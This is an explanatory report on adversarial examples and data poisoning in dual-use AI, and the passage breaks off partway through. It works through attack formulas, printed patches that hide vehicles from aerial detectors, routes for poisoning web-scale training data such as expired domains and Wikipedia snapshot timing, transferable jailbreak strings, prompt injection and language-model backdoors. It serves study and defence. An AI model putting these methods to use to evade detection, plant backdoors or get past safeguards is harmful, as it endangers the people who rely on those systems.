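# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning in Dual-Use AI: Attacks, Norms and Government Action

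## What the two attacks are, and why shared AI systems concern governments

Adversarial examples and data poisoning are two ways of making an artificial intelligence (AI) model fail on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input often still looks normal to a person. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of the data a model learns from, so that the finished model misbehaves. Both attacks exploit machine learning, the family of techniques behind nearly all current AI, in which software extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

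Governments care about these attacks because they increasingly use the same models, and the same underlying data, as everyone else. An army may analyse drone footage with software that began as an academic project, and a ministry may build on a language model that a company trained on the public web. A model that finds vehicles in photographs taken from above, for example, is useful to both relief agencies and armies.

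### How a vehicle detector learns

The work starts with labelled pictures. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a public collection of satellite images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. The team cut the images into squares one kilometre on a side. Trained workers drew a box around every object they could make out and gave it one of 60 labels, such as "small car" or "building". They labelled about a million objects across 1,400 square kilometres. Workers checked one another, supervisors checked the workers, and experts compared samples from each batch with their own labels. A batch passed if it included 95% of the objects the experts had marked and if 75% of its boxes were right. Honest labelling at this scale therefore leaves many errors in the data, which makes a poisoner's changes harder to spot.

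A model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software runs the model on a labelled image, measures how far the model's boxes and labels are from the workers', and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers hold back some images to test the model on pictures it was not trained on. Lam and colleagues put about 59% of their objects in the training set and divided the rest between two sets for checking. Once in use, the model receives new images and returns boxes, labels and a confidence score for each, usually with its parameters fixed.

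Detectors also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, so a missed object is poor evidence of an attack. In the first tests on the xView image collection, in 2018, detectors almost never found pickup trucks correctly, although the collection contained more than a thousand of them.

Few teams train a detector from scratch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) worked with YOLOv3, a widely used detector. It was pre-trained (first trained at large scale on general data) on COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs. It was then fine-tuned (trained further to adapt it to a task) on aerial pictures of cars from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. A team that builds a detector this way relies on a design and two datasets from other people, and can inspect only part of what it inherits.

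### Where each attack enters

Woo and Lee attacked their detector at the point of use, without changing the detector itself. They laid a printed poster of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or printed strips 3.2 metres long on the ground beside it, and then photographed the car from the air. A computer had designed the printed patterns by adjusting them step by step to lower the detector's confidence that any object was there. In simulation the strips worked best, cutting that confidence by about 86% on average. In real scenes the roof poster held up better because it stayed in view.

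People would notice a poster on a car roof and still recognise the car, but other alterations are much harder to spot. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) used a photograph of a university building that a common image-recognition model labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn made a series of tiny changes to the image, the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to the human eye.

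Poisoning happens during training. Suppose an attacker can slip pictures into a public collection of aerial images. If enough of them showed unlabelled trucks, any detector trained on that collection would be worse at finding trucks, and its developers would probably notice when they tested it. A more careful attacker would add pictures in which only the trucks with a certain painted mark are labelled "building". The detector would then learn to find other trucks properly but mistake marked ones for buildings, and tests on photographs without the mark would give normal results. Such hidden behaviour, which appears only when a chosen signal is present, is called a backdoor, and the word, mark or pattern that activates it is called the trigger.

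From the air, a painted trigger and a printed adversarial pattern could look much alike. The adversarial pattern exploits weaknesses that the model already had, whereas the trigger works because someone planted a response to it in advance. To carry out a backdoor attack, an attacker must therefore corrupt the training data and later get the trigger in front of the camera. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note this need for influence at both stages in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the field's standard vocabulary, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

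How worrying a demonstrated attack is depends on its threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Woo and Lee assume an attacker who wants the detector to miss a vehicle, can print patterns and place them in the scene, and knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. Researchers assume full knowledge to show the worst that could happen, but a real adversary would seldom have it about a secret military model. Secrecy gives only limited protection, however. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes how an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, prepare altered inputs against it and use them on the real target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer.

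Defenders want a robust model, one that keeps performing well when its inputs or training data change, whether by chance or on purpose. Deliberate changes can be much harder to withstand. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) covered images of handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, and the model still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes less than a tenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. So a detector that copes with haze and camera shake may have no resistance to someone who is trying to defeat it. Ordinary accuracy is not a safe guide to robustness either. Biggio and Roli warn that the more accurate of two models may fail sooner as attacks grow stronger, and they recommend testing models against attacks of increasing strength before choosing between them.

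### Why there is usually no patch

Ordinary hacking tends to exploit a mistake in code. For example, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, an attacker can use the overflow to run commands on the machine. Once the vendor learns of the mistake, it can fix it with a patch.

The vehicle detector's weakness lies in the patterns the model learned, not in its code, which does what its programmers intended. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) compares exploiting this weakness to the Allies' use of inflatable tanks in England before D-Day. German analysts looked for the shapes and markings of tanks in aerial photographs, and the painted balloons had both. A model also matches patterns, but they differ from those a person would use, so a few odd marks may be enough to fool it, whereas the Allies needed convincing balloons.

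Lohn points out that both attacks can succeed without anyone breaking into the victim's computers, which leaves defenders with fewer chances to notice. Developers can retrain a model, and one of the better defences is to mix correctly labelled adversarial examples into the training data. But Vassilev and colleagues report that this usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs, and that stronger attacks later defeated many published defences. They also note that the widely used learning algorithms have no mathematical proofs of security comparable to those behind much of modern cryptography.

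Comiter wrote in 2019 that the underlying limitations "currently cannot be fixed". That is still mostly true of the model alone, but the system around it can catch some errors. In Lohn's example, a car that misreads a stop sign may still brake because its radar detects crossing traffic. Similarly, an analyst may look again at a car park that the software has labelled empty. In practice, these attacks also overlap with ordinary hacking. A poisoner may break into a server to alter training data, and a thief who steals a model gains inside knowledge that makes adversarial examples easier to design. Ordinary computer security blocks those routes, but it does little to stop physical attacks such as placing a poster on a roof.

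### From spam filters to security policy

The research began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a filter and leave it readable. Poisoning research reached spam filters a few years later. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, added 101 messages full of ordinary words to a training set of 10,000. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and rejected so much legitimate mail that most people would have switched it off. (The added messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the rest.) In 2013 a group around Biggio and a group around Szegedy independently worked out how to compute misleading inputs for neural networks, the type of model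 behind most modern AI. Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying what such networks learn rather than their security, found the effect in deep networks for recognising images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also found that the same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different pictures. Thousands of papers followed. Policy attention began in about 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, companies and think tanks, listed both attacks among the unresolved vulnerabilities of AI. Comiter and Lohn then wrote directly for policymakers.

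### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Brundage and colleagues call AI a dual-use technology, a term with two easily confused senses. In the first, a technology has both civilian and military users. The vehicle detector is an example. A Pentagon innovation unit and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency assembled xView to encourage new tools for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). Anyone could then train on it, so a relief agency counting cars after a flood and an army looking for a convoy could use the same images.

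The other sense concerns knowledge that helps attackers and defenders alike. Woo and Lee's paper gives the size of their posters and the formula that produced them, which could help someone hide a vehicle or help an engineer test a detector before buying it. Developers who train a model to resist adversarial examples must also generate them first, by much the same calculation that an attacker would use. The attacker may not always be in the wrong. Comiter gives the example of people who use such methods to protect themselves from an autocratic government's surveillance.

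Both senses of "dual-use" matter to governments. When civilians and soldiers depend on the same model, somebody has to decide who is responsible for protecting it, and an attack aimed at one group may harm the other. Brundage and colleagues add that identical systems can fail together, so one attack can disable many machines at once. When the same knowledge serves attack and defence, a government that suppresses it hinders its own engineers, but publishing it may help the government's enemies.

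In 2026 these worries are close to the centre of security policy. INSS (2026), Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, published a memorandum on data poisoning with support from the country's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research arm. INSS argues that a conventional cyber operation usually needs access to a protected system and propaganda needs an audience, whereas a poisoner may only have to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. A model can then pass the effects on to officials who never saw that material. The argument is reasonable, but none of the memorandum's four main cases involves a military system; they concern a chatbot, public web resources, a propaganda network and a medical dosing model. In the United States, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises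 the AI sector's lack of formal status as critical infrastructure. AI is now used throughout government, defence and critical infrastructure, but without that status the sector lacks the arrangements for sharing information and setting protection standards that would come with it.

### Three kinds of norm

Much of what governments might do about this involves norms, which are shared expectations about proper conduct. People use the word for expectations that vary widely in strength.

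Binding law has legal consequences for those who break it. It includes treaties between states as well as domestic statutes and regulations. Comiter's main proposal was for domestic law, under which regulators would require security measures against these attacks for government AI and for private uses where an attack would severely harm society.

Political commitments between states are public promises that create no legal duty, so courts cannot enforce them. A government that breaks one may still lose trust or encourage others to break theirs. Lohn suggested that the United States could lead by setting norms of restraint, which would most easily take the form of political commitments. Lohn also saw that restraint would mean giving up attacks on an adversary's models that might keep worrying AI weapons out of service.

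Professional practice is what researchers, engineers and companies expect of one another. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to report weaknesses responsibly, as is customary in computer security, and to consider assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. Colleagues, employers and customers enforce such practices unevenly.

A document's issuer does not reliably indicate which kind of norm it contains. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues carries the name of the US Department of Commerce, but according to its opening pages, the guidance is voluntary and has no force of law. A company can ignore it without penalty unless a regulation or contract makes part of it compulsory.

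## Adversarial examples: how an altered input misleads a trained model

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors. An attacker produces an adversarial example by leaving the parameters unchanged and altering the input to increase the error. Both tasks use the same calculation, so anyone with a copy of the model and ordinary training software can attempt the attack.

### Computing the alteration

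Developers measure a model's error on an input with a number called the loss (L). The loss is near zero when the model gives the right answer with high confidence, and large when it is confidently wrong. A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. For each pixel, software can calculate how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates is called the gradient (∇ₓL). Slightly brightening a pixel raises the loss if its rate is positive, and slightly darkening it raises the loss if its rate is negative.

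Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. The attacker runs the model on the image, compares the output with the correct label and computes the gradient of the loss. The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The attacker multiplies these values by a small number, ε (epsilon), and adds the result to the image, so each pixel shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

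A simple linear model shows why such small shifts can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one means "no vehicle". Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a picture of a truck scores 0.6. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, so the model classifies the picture as "no vehicle".

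Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. The typical shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, which leaves the score close to 0.6. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with the square root of n. An attacker can therefore shift the score more with a large photograph than with a small one, if the weights stay the same size.

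Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The altered images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These changes were visible (a quarter of the range from black to white), but people could still read the digits. Much smaller changes work on ordinary photographs. A change about as small as the finest brightness step in a standard image file altered the answer of one large image-recognition network.

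Researchers dispute why the arithmetic of a linear model should apply to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build networks largely from near-linear parts, because these are easier to train, and that the networks therefore share the weakness of linear models. A common kind of network is made of many linear pieces. If the linear explanation were strictly right, a picture and its altered copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements showing that they lie on different pieces, and that the pieces are packed more tightly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear account still explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it is an incomplete theory of deep networks.

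### Repeating the step

A single step relies on a gradient measured at the starting point, and in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised a stronger attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point close to the original image. It computes the gradient, takes a small step, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Then it computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats. In symbols:

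next x' = Π(x' + α·sign(∇L(x')))

where α is the size of the small step and Π is the pulling back. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can run the same procedure in reverse, lowering the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the right one.

Madry's group ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs tended to end at similar levels of loss, as *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts, and the group took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiments don't prove this, but the attack became the usual first test of any defence, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as the standard benchmark.

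### Attacking a model from outside

All of this assumes that the attacker has the model, but alterations computed on a substitute model can also mislead the original. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US non-profit research institute, measured how much access to the model matters. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, and it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge. Whenever the attacker lacked the real parameters, the researchers trained a substitute model and computed the alterations on that.

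| What the attacker knows | Accuracy of the target under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who had stolen it. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera weakened the attack by only another two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues still advise armed forces to protect their parameters and data, since an attacker without them must collect and label substitute data, which takes time and money. They also warn that results from a toy model and dataset may not apply to a fielded model.

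Attacks transfer less reliably between systems that locate objects in a scene. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which patterns made for the popular detector YOLOv2 had little effect on a detector with a different design, or even on YOLOv2's successor. Some attackers therefore design a pattern against several detectors at once.

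### Objects that fool a camera

Changing the pixels of an image file requires access to the file. An attacker without that access has to change the scene instead, and the change must still mislead the model when a camera captures it. Early printed adversarial examples often failed once the camera moved or the light changed.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the variation into the calculation. Instead of attacking one picture of an object, their software draws many random views of it, with different distances, angles, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It then adjusts the object's surface pattern to do well on average across all of them. The quantity it maximises is the average, over random views t, of

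log P(y | t(x')) − λ·d(t(x'), t(x))

The first term is high when the model gives the wrong label y that the attacker wants. The second term penalizes the visible difference d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The team chose ten computer models of everyday things and picked 20 wrong labels at random for each. Across simulated views, the resulting 200 patterns made the classifier give the chosen label 83% of the time on average. The team then 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to be labelled a rifle and a baseball meant to be labelled an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in ten. It had labelled unaltered prints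 correctly every time.

The turtle showed that a physical adversarial example could survive a change of viewpoint, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an adversary could make one. The team had complete access to the classifier and controlled the printing. They also found that a pattern generally has to be more conspicuous to survive a wider range of conditions.

Most later work has used printed patches, which an attacker can lay on or beside an object without remaking it. Du and colleagues tried to hide cars from an aerial detector. They photographed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used these images to design patterns that would lower the detector's highest confidence score anywhere in the image. Two extra terms in the optimisation objective kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth, since a camera would not capture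 fine speckle. They printed the patterns on coated paper, put them on or around their own three cars and filmed the same places again.

The cars' average scores fell by between 25% and 80%. The detector does not report a car that scores below a cutoff, and the team used a cutoff of 0.5 when labelling its pictures. Two cars in the car park that had scored above 0.9 fell to 0.32 and 0.40, so the detector would not report them at that cutoff. It would still report a car whose score fell by a quarter from 0.9, to about 0.67. In the car park, a roof poster lowered the score of a blue car in shade by 79%, but that of a white car in sunlight by only 25%.

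Some of the effect may also come from covering part of the car. In the team's computer simulations, posters of random coloured noise cut scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, while the best designed posters cut them by 71% and 88%. The field test had no random posters, so it is unclear how much of the real-world drop came from the design.

### Would it work in a war?

A test in which a drone films a car park that the attacker has already photographed from the air favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues examined a harder case, in which a US force searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted radio. The force uses AI to sift the data and people to confirm what it flags, and the enemy wants the AI to miss the asset. The researchers left out an enemy who breaks into the network and edits the images there, reasoning that such an intruder could also do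 more destructive things.

The researchers drove a Jeep around a stretch of high desert with scattered buildings and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They used three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead or vehicle images, and assumed that the enemy knew everything about the detectors. Adversarial patches added to the video digitally reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches interfered with the detectors at low altitude, in some frames causing them to register the Jeep as two objects. The printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

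The RAND team reasoned from this that hiding something from an aircraft many kilometres away might take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. They also argued that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds (one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second), often enough for tracking software to follow it. This argument is strong if the failures are spread evenly, but a patch that works from one side and fails from the other would leave longer gaps between detections.

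The 100-foot limit does not apply to other cameras. Du's posters still lowered scores at 40 and 60 metres, or roughly 130 and 200 feet. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, which varies with the lens and sensor as well as the height. A sharper camera would preserve the pattern from farther away, but the attacker cannot choose the camera.

In radar and audio tests, RAND found that crude methods usually worked as well for an enemy as sophisticated ones, or better. Simulating a one-foot-wide metal reflector on top of each vehicle in radar images cut a detector's precision score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56%. A bright reflector also draws attention to the vehicle it is meant to conceal. For intercepted speech, RAND tested a system that recognised Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated adversarial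 alteration reduced this to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56% and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which listeners would not notice, reduced it to 32%. RAND was still most worried about future attacks on audio, because newer ones had worked through loudspeakers in quiet rooms and without inside knowledge of the model.

They concluded overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than the academic literature implies. Consistent with this, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that academic attacks often ignore operational limits, and that an adversary who already has access to the computers will often find ordinary hacking more practical.

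I would be wrong to stretch RAND's finding to every use of adversarial examples, and its authors do not.

The study covered only hiding, not decoys, which an enemy can use to make software report so many false targets that the people checking its reports are overwhelmed. The enemy may also have more control than the Jeep test allowed. Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute argues in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* that armies most want to send machines where it is too dangerous to send soldiers. In those places, the other side controls the surroundings and has time to prepare them. This is a good reason to be cautious about RAND's result, though Alhajjar offers no field test that contradicts it.

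The US military's research agency, DARPA, considers the question open. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to test fielded systems, states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. RAND infers a low risk from the difficulty of the attacks, but DARPA's view is that nobody has investigated the risk properly. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, that can attack the military's own AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* announced the 24-month programme in March 2025. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian explained that the plan was to spend nine months on exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles and then repeat them with drones.

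Bastian thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, data links or surroundings. The rules reflect this view, and under DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), tampering with the computer running a model counts as a valid attack. The work is still in progress, and in May 2026 Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests.

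*ARMOR* (2026), an academic paper on aerial car detectors, does little to fill the gap in the meantime. It covers roof patches and a fixed camera overlooking a street. That is a traffic-monitoring problem, and it is much easier for an attacker than a moving aircraft at long range.

### Hostile text

Language models have a related weakness. Text is made of separate words and symbols, so an attacker cannot change each one by a tiny amount such as 0.01. The attacker can still search for wording that produces a forbidden or wrong response, and this wording can transfer to other models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed strings of text on openly available models and found that the same strings got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots.

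An altered input can do more harm when the model is an agent, a system that can browse, send messages or run programs for its user. An agent may read a web page or email containing planted instructions and carry them out as if they came from the user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The planted text need not be subtle or look like noise, because models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are supposed to work on. DARPA left language models out of SABER, so the programme will not show how well military agents resist prompt injection.

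### Defences and what they cost

The most established defence is adversarial training, which mixes correctly labelled adversarial examples into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its altered copy, and kept making new copies as the model changed. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of similar size hardly helped because, as the worked example showed, random changes seldom combine to push the model towards a wrong answer. When the adversarially trained model misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

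Training against the repeated-step attack protects a model better but takes much more computation. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* reports that Madry's group used between 7 and 100 attack steps for each example, and networks ten times larger because a robust model has to learn more complicated boundaries between categories.

Accuracy also falls, except on very easy tasks such as recognising digits. A common benchmark uses small colour photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Even with such small pictures and so strict a limit, the hardened model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) was only about 74% accurate under attack, a record at the time. It got about 94% of unaltered pictures right, whereas the best ordinary models get more than 99%.

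These scores come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Certified robustness removes that doubt by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given input. In one widely used method, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn it. This guarantee holds with very high probability, but not certainty, because the software samples the noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers for 49% of the photographs in a large test with a thousand categories. The permitted change was tiny, equivalent to moving one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The method also requires many runs of the model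 per image, and a certificate for such small changes does not protect against larger ones, such as a poster on a car roof.

Many other defences looked strong when published but failed against later attacks. Often they had made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness, for example by adding a processing step that blocked the usual calculation. An attacker who knew about that step could approximate it, or compute the alteration on a substitute model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven depended on this effect, and the paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and one in part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models with attacks adapted to them. The attacks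 got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked. *ARMOR* uses transferred attacks to represent a realistic opponent who knows nothing of the defence, and attacks designed around the defence to represent the worst-case opponent. The distinction matters for RAND's own experiments, in which scrambling the pixels before they reached the model made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by about 20%. The researchers did not test an enemy who had learned the scrambling method.

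Armed forces can also make an attacker's job harder without a more robust model. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. They also recommend running separate detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image. They argue that a simple majority vote among sensors is not enough, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with no attacker involved. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her past movement. A better system would keep tracking an object even while its sensors disagreed about what the object was.

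RAND also recommends preparing for failure. Once engineers know of a particular adversarial pattern, they can usually retrain the model to resist it, as the radar test showed, though other patterns will still work. RAND estimates that developing such a fix would take days to weeks and sending out the new software would take hours. It could not estimate how long people would take to notice the attack, which would depend on luck and on how often they check the software's results.

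## Data poisoning: how corrupted training data changes a model

Poisoned training data changes a model's parameters, so every copy of the trained model carries the fault, whereas an adversarial example misleads a model on one input at a time.

Poisoning works through ordinary training. The software adjusts the parameters (θ) to make the total loss over all the examples as small as possible:

total loss = Σ L(honest examples; θ) + Σ L(planted examples; θ)

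Training treats honest and planted examples alike. Where they contradict each other, the model usually learns the label that the larger group supports. If a certain truck is labeled "truck" in a hundred pictures and "building" in one, the model will still call it a truck. A trigger avoids most of this conflict because honest examples hardly ever contain it, so the model can fit the planted examples with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest. This helps explain how a few examples can create a backdoor while ordinary test scores stay the same.

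### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse at everything, and ordinary tests usually reveal the damage. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives label swapping as its example of this kind of attack.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a chosen subject without changing its other answers. It needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get a wrong answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into a language model's training data at a rate of 0.001%. Harmful answers to their test prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. Checking the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92%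 of the harmful ones, though nearly one in five warnings was false.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, which makes it the hardest of these faults to find by testing. The trigger can be a patch on a picture, a rare word, a style of writing or a colour filter over a whole photograph.

Corrupting the documents that a system looks up is a different attack from poisoning its training data. Many chatbots search the web or an internal library before they answer, and some agents keep notes from earlier tasks. False material in these sources can mislead the system without changing the model's parameters. The attack works as soon as the system retrieves the document and stops when the operator deletes it. Someone who poisons training data may have to wait months for the next model, but deleting the source afterwards does not fix models already trained on it.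 Both attacks can look the same to a user, which complicates the study of real cases such as the Pravda propaganda network.

### From a web page to a training set

Researchers long assumed that an attacker could alter training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could actually do so.

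The first attack exploits how researchers share large image collections. Storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent a maintainer from distributing the pictures, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. But website owners only lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same, so a model trained on the new download learns to connect the caption with the attacker's picture.

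All ten collections the team examined were vulnerable to this attack. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections, which is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. To see whether people still downloaded the old lists, they bought six lapsed domains for each collection and recorded the requests, sending back an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

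To measure the effect, they then used their own computers to replace 1,000 pictures in a copy of LAION-400M, or about one in 400,000, and train an image model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism there within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia's operators took twice a month. Each snapshot copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A false statement added just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live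 page.

Without editing any articles, the team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English ones. They based the estimate on their prediction errors and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed bad changes. In practice, blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would lower the percentage, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and in the most vulnerable an attacker could have poisoned 25.3% of articles. The researchers also searched two image collections for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

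Most training text comes from broader crawls of the web, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get through. They scanned about 182,000 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put planted comments into stored copies of such pages and ran the software that one open project uses to prepare its training data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for length, language and quality passed 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

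0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

A 0.13% share is small, but it would affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to the same training set. The figure comes from a simulation and may be too high, since some sites would block automated posting. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they did not work for poisoning because a script loads them later, so they do not appear in the page that the crawler saves.

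An attacker could poison data more directly through contractors, because they write or label examples themselves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an adversary could infiltrate the firms that supply fine-tuning data, although there is less research on how practical this is.

A buyer can also acquire a backdoor by downloading a model that already contains one, without handling any poisoned data. The supplier may have trained the model on planted examples or edited its parameters directly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all the outside data and models it uses.

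### How much poison is enough

Before 2025, experiments on language models usually poisoned a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attack requires a fixed share, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker must supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents constant.

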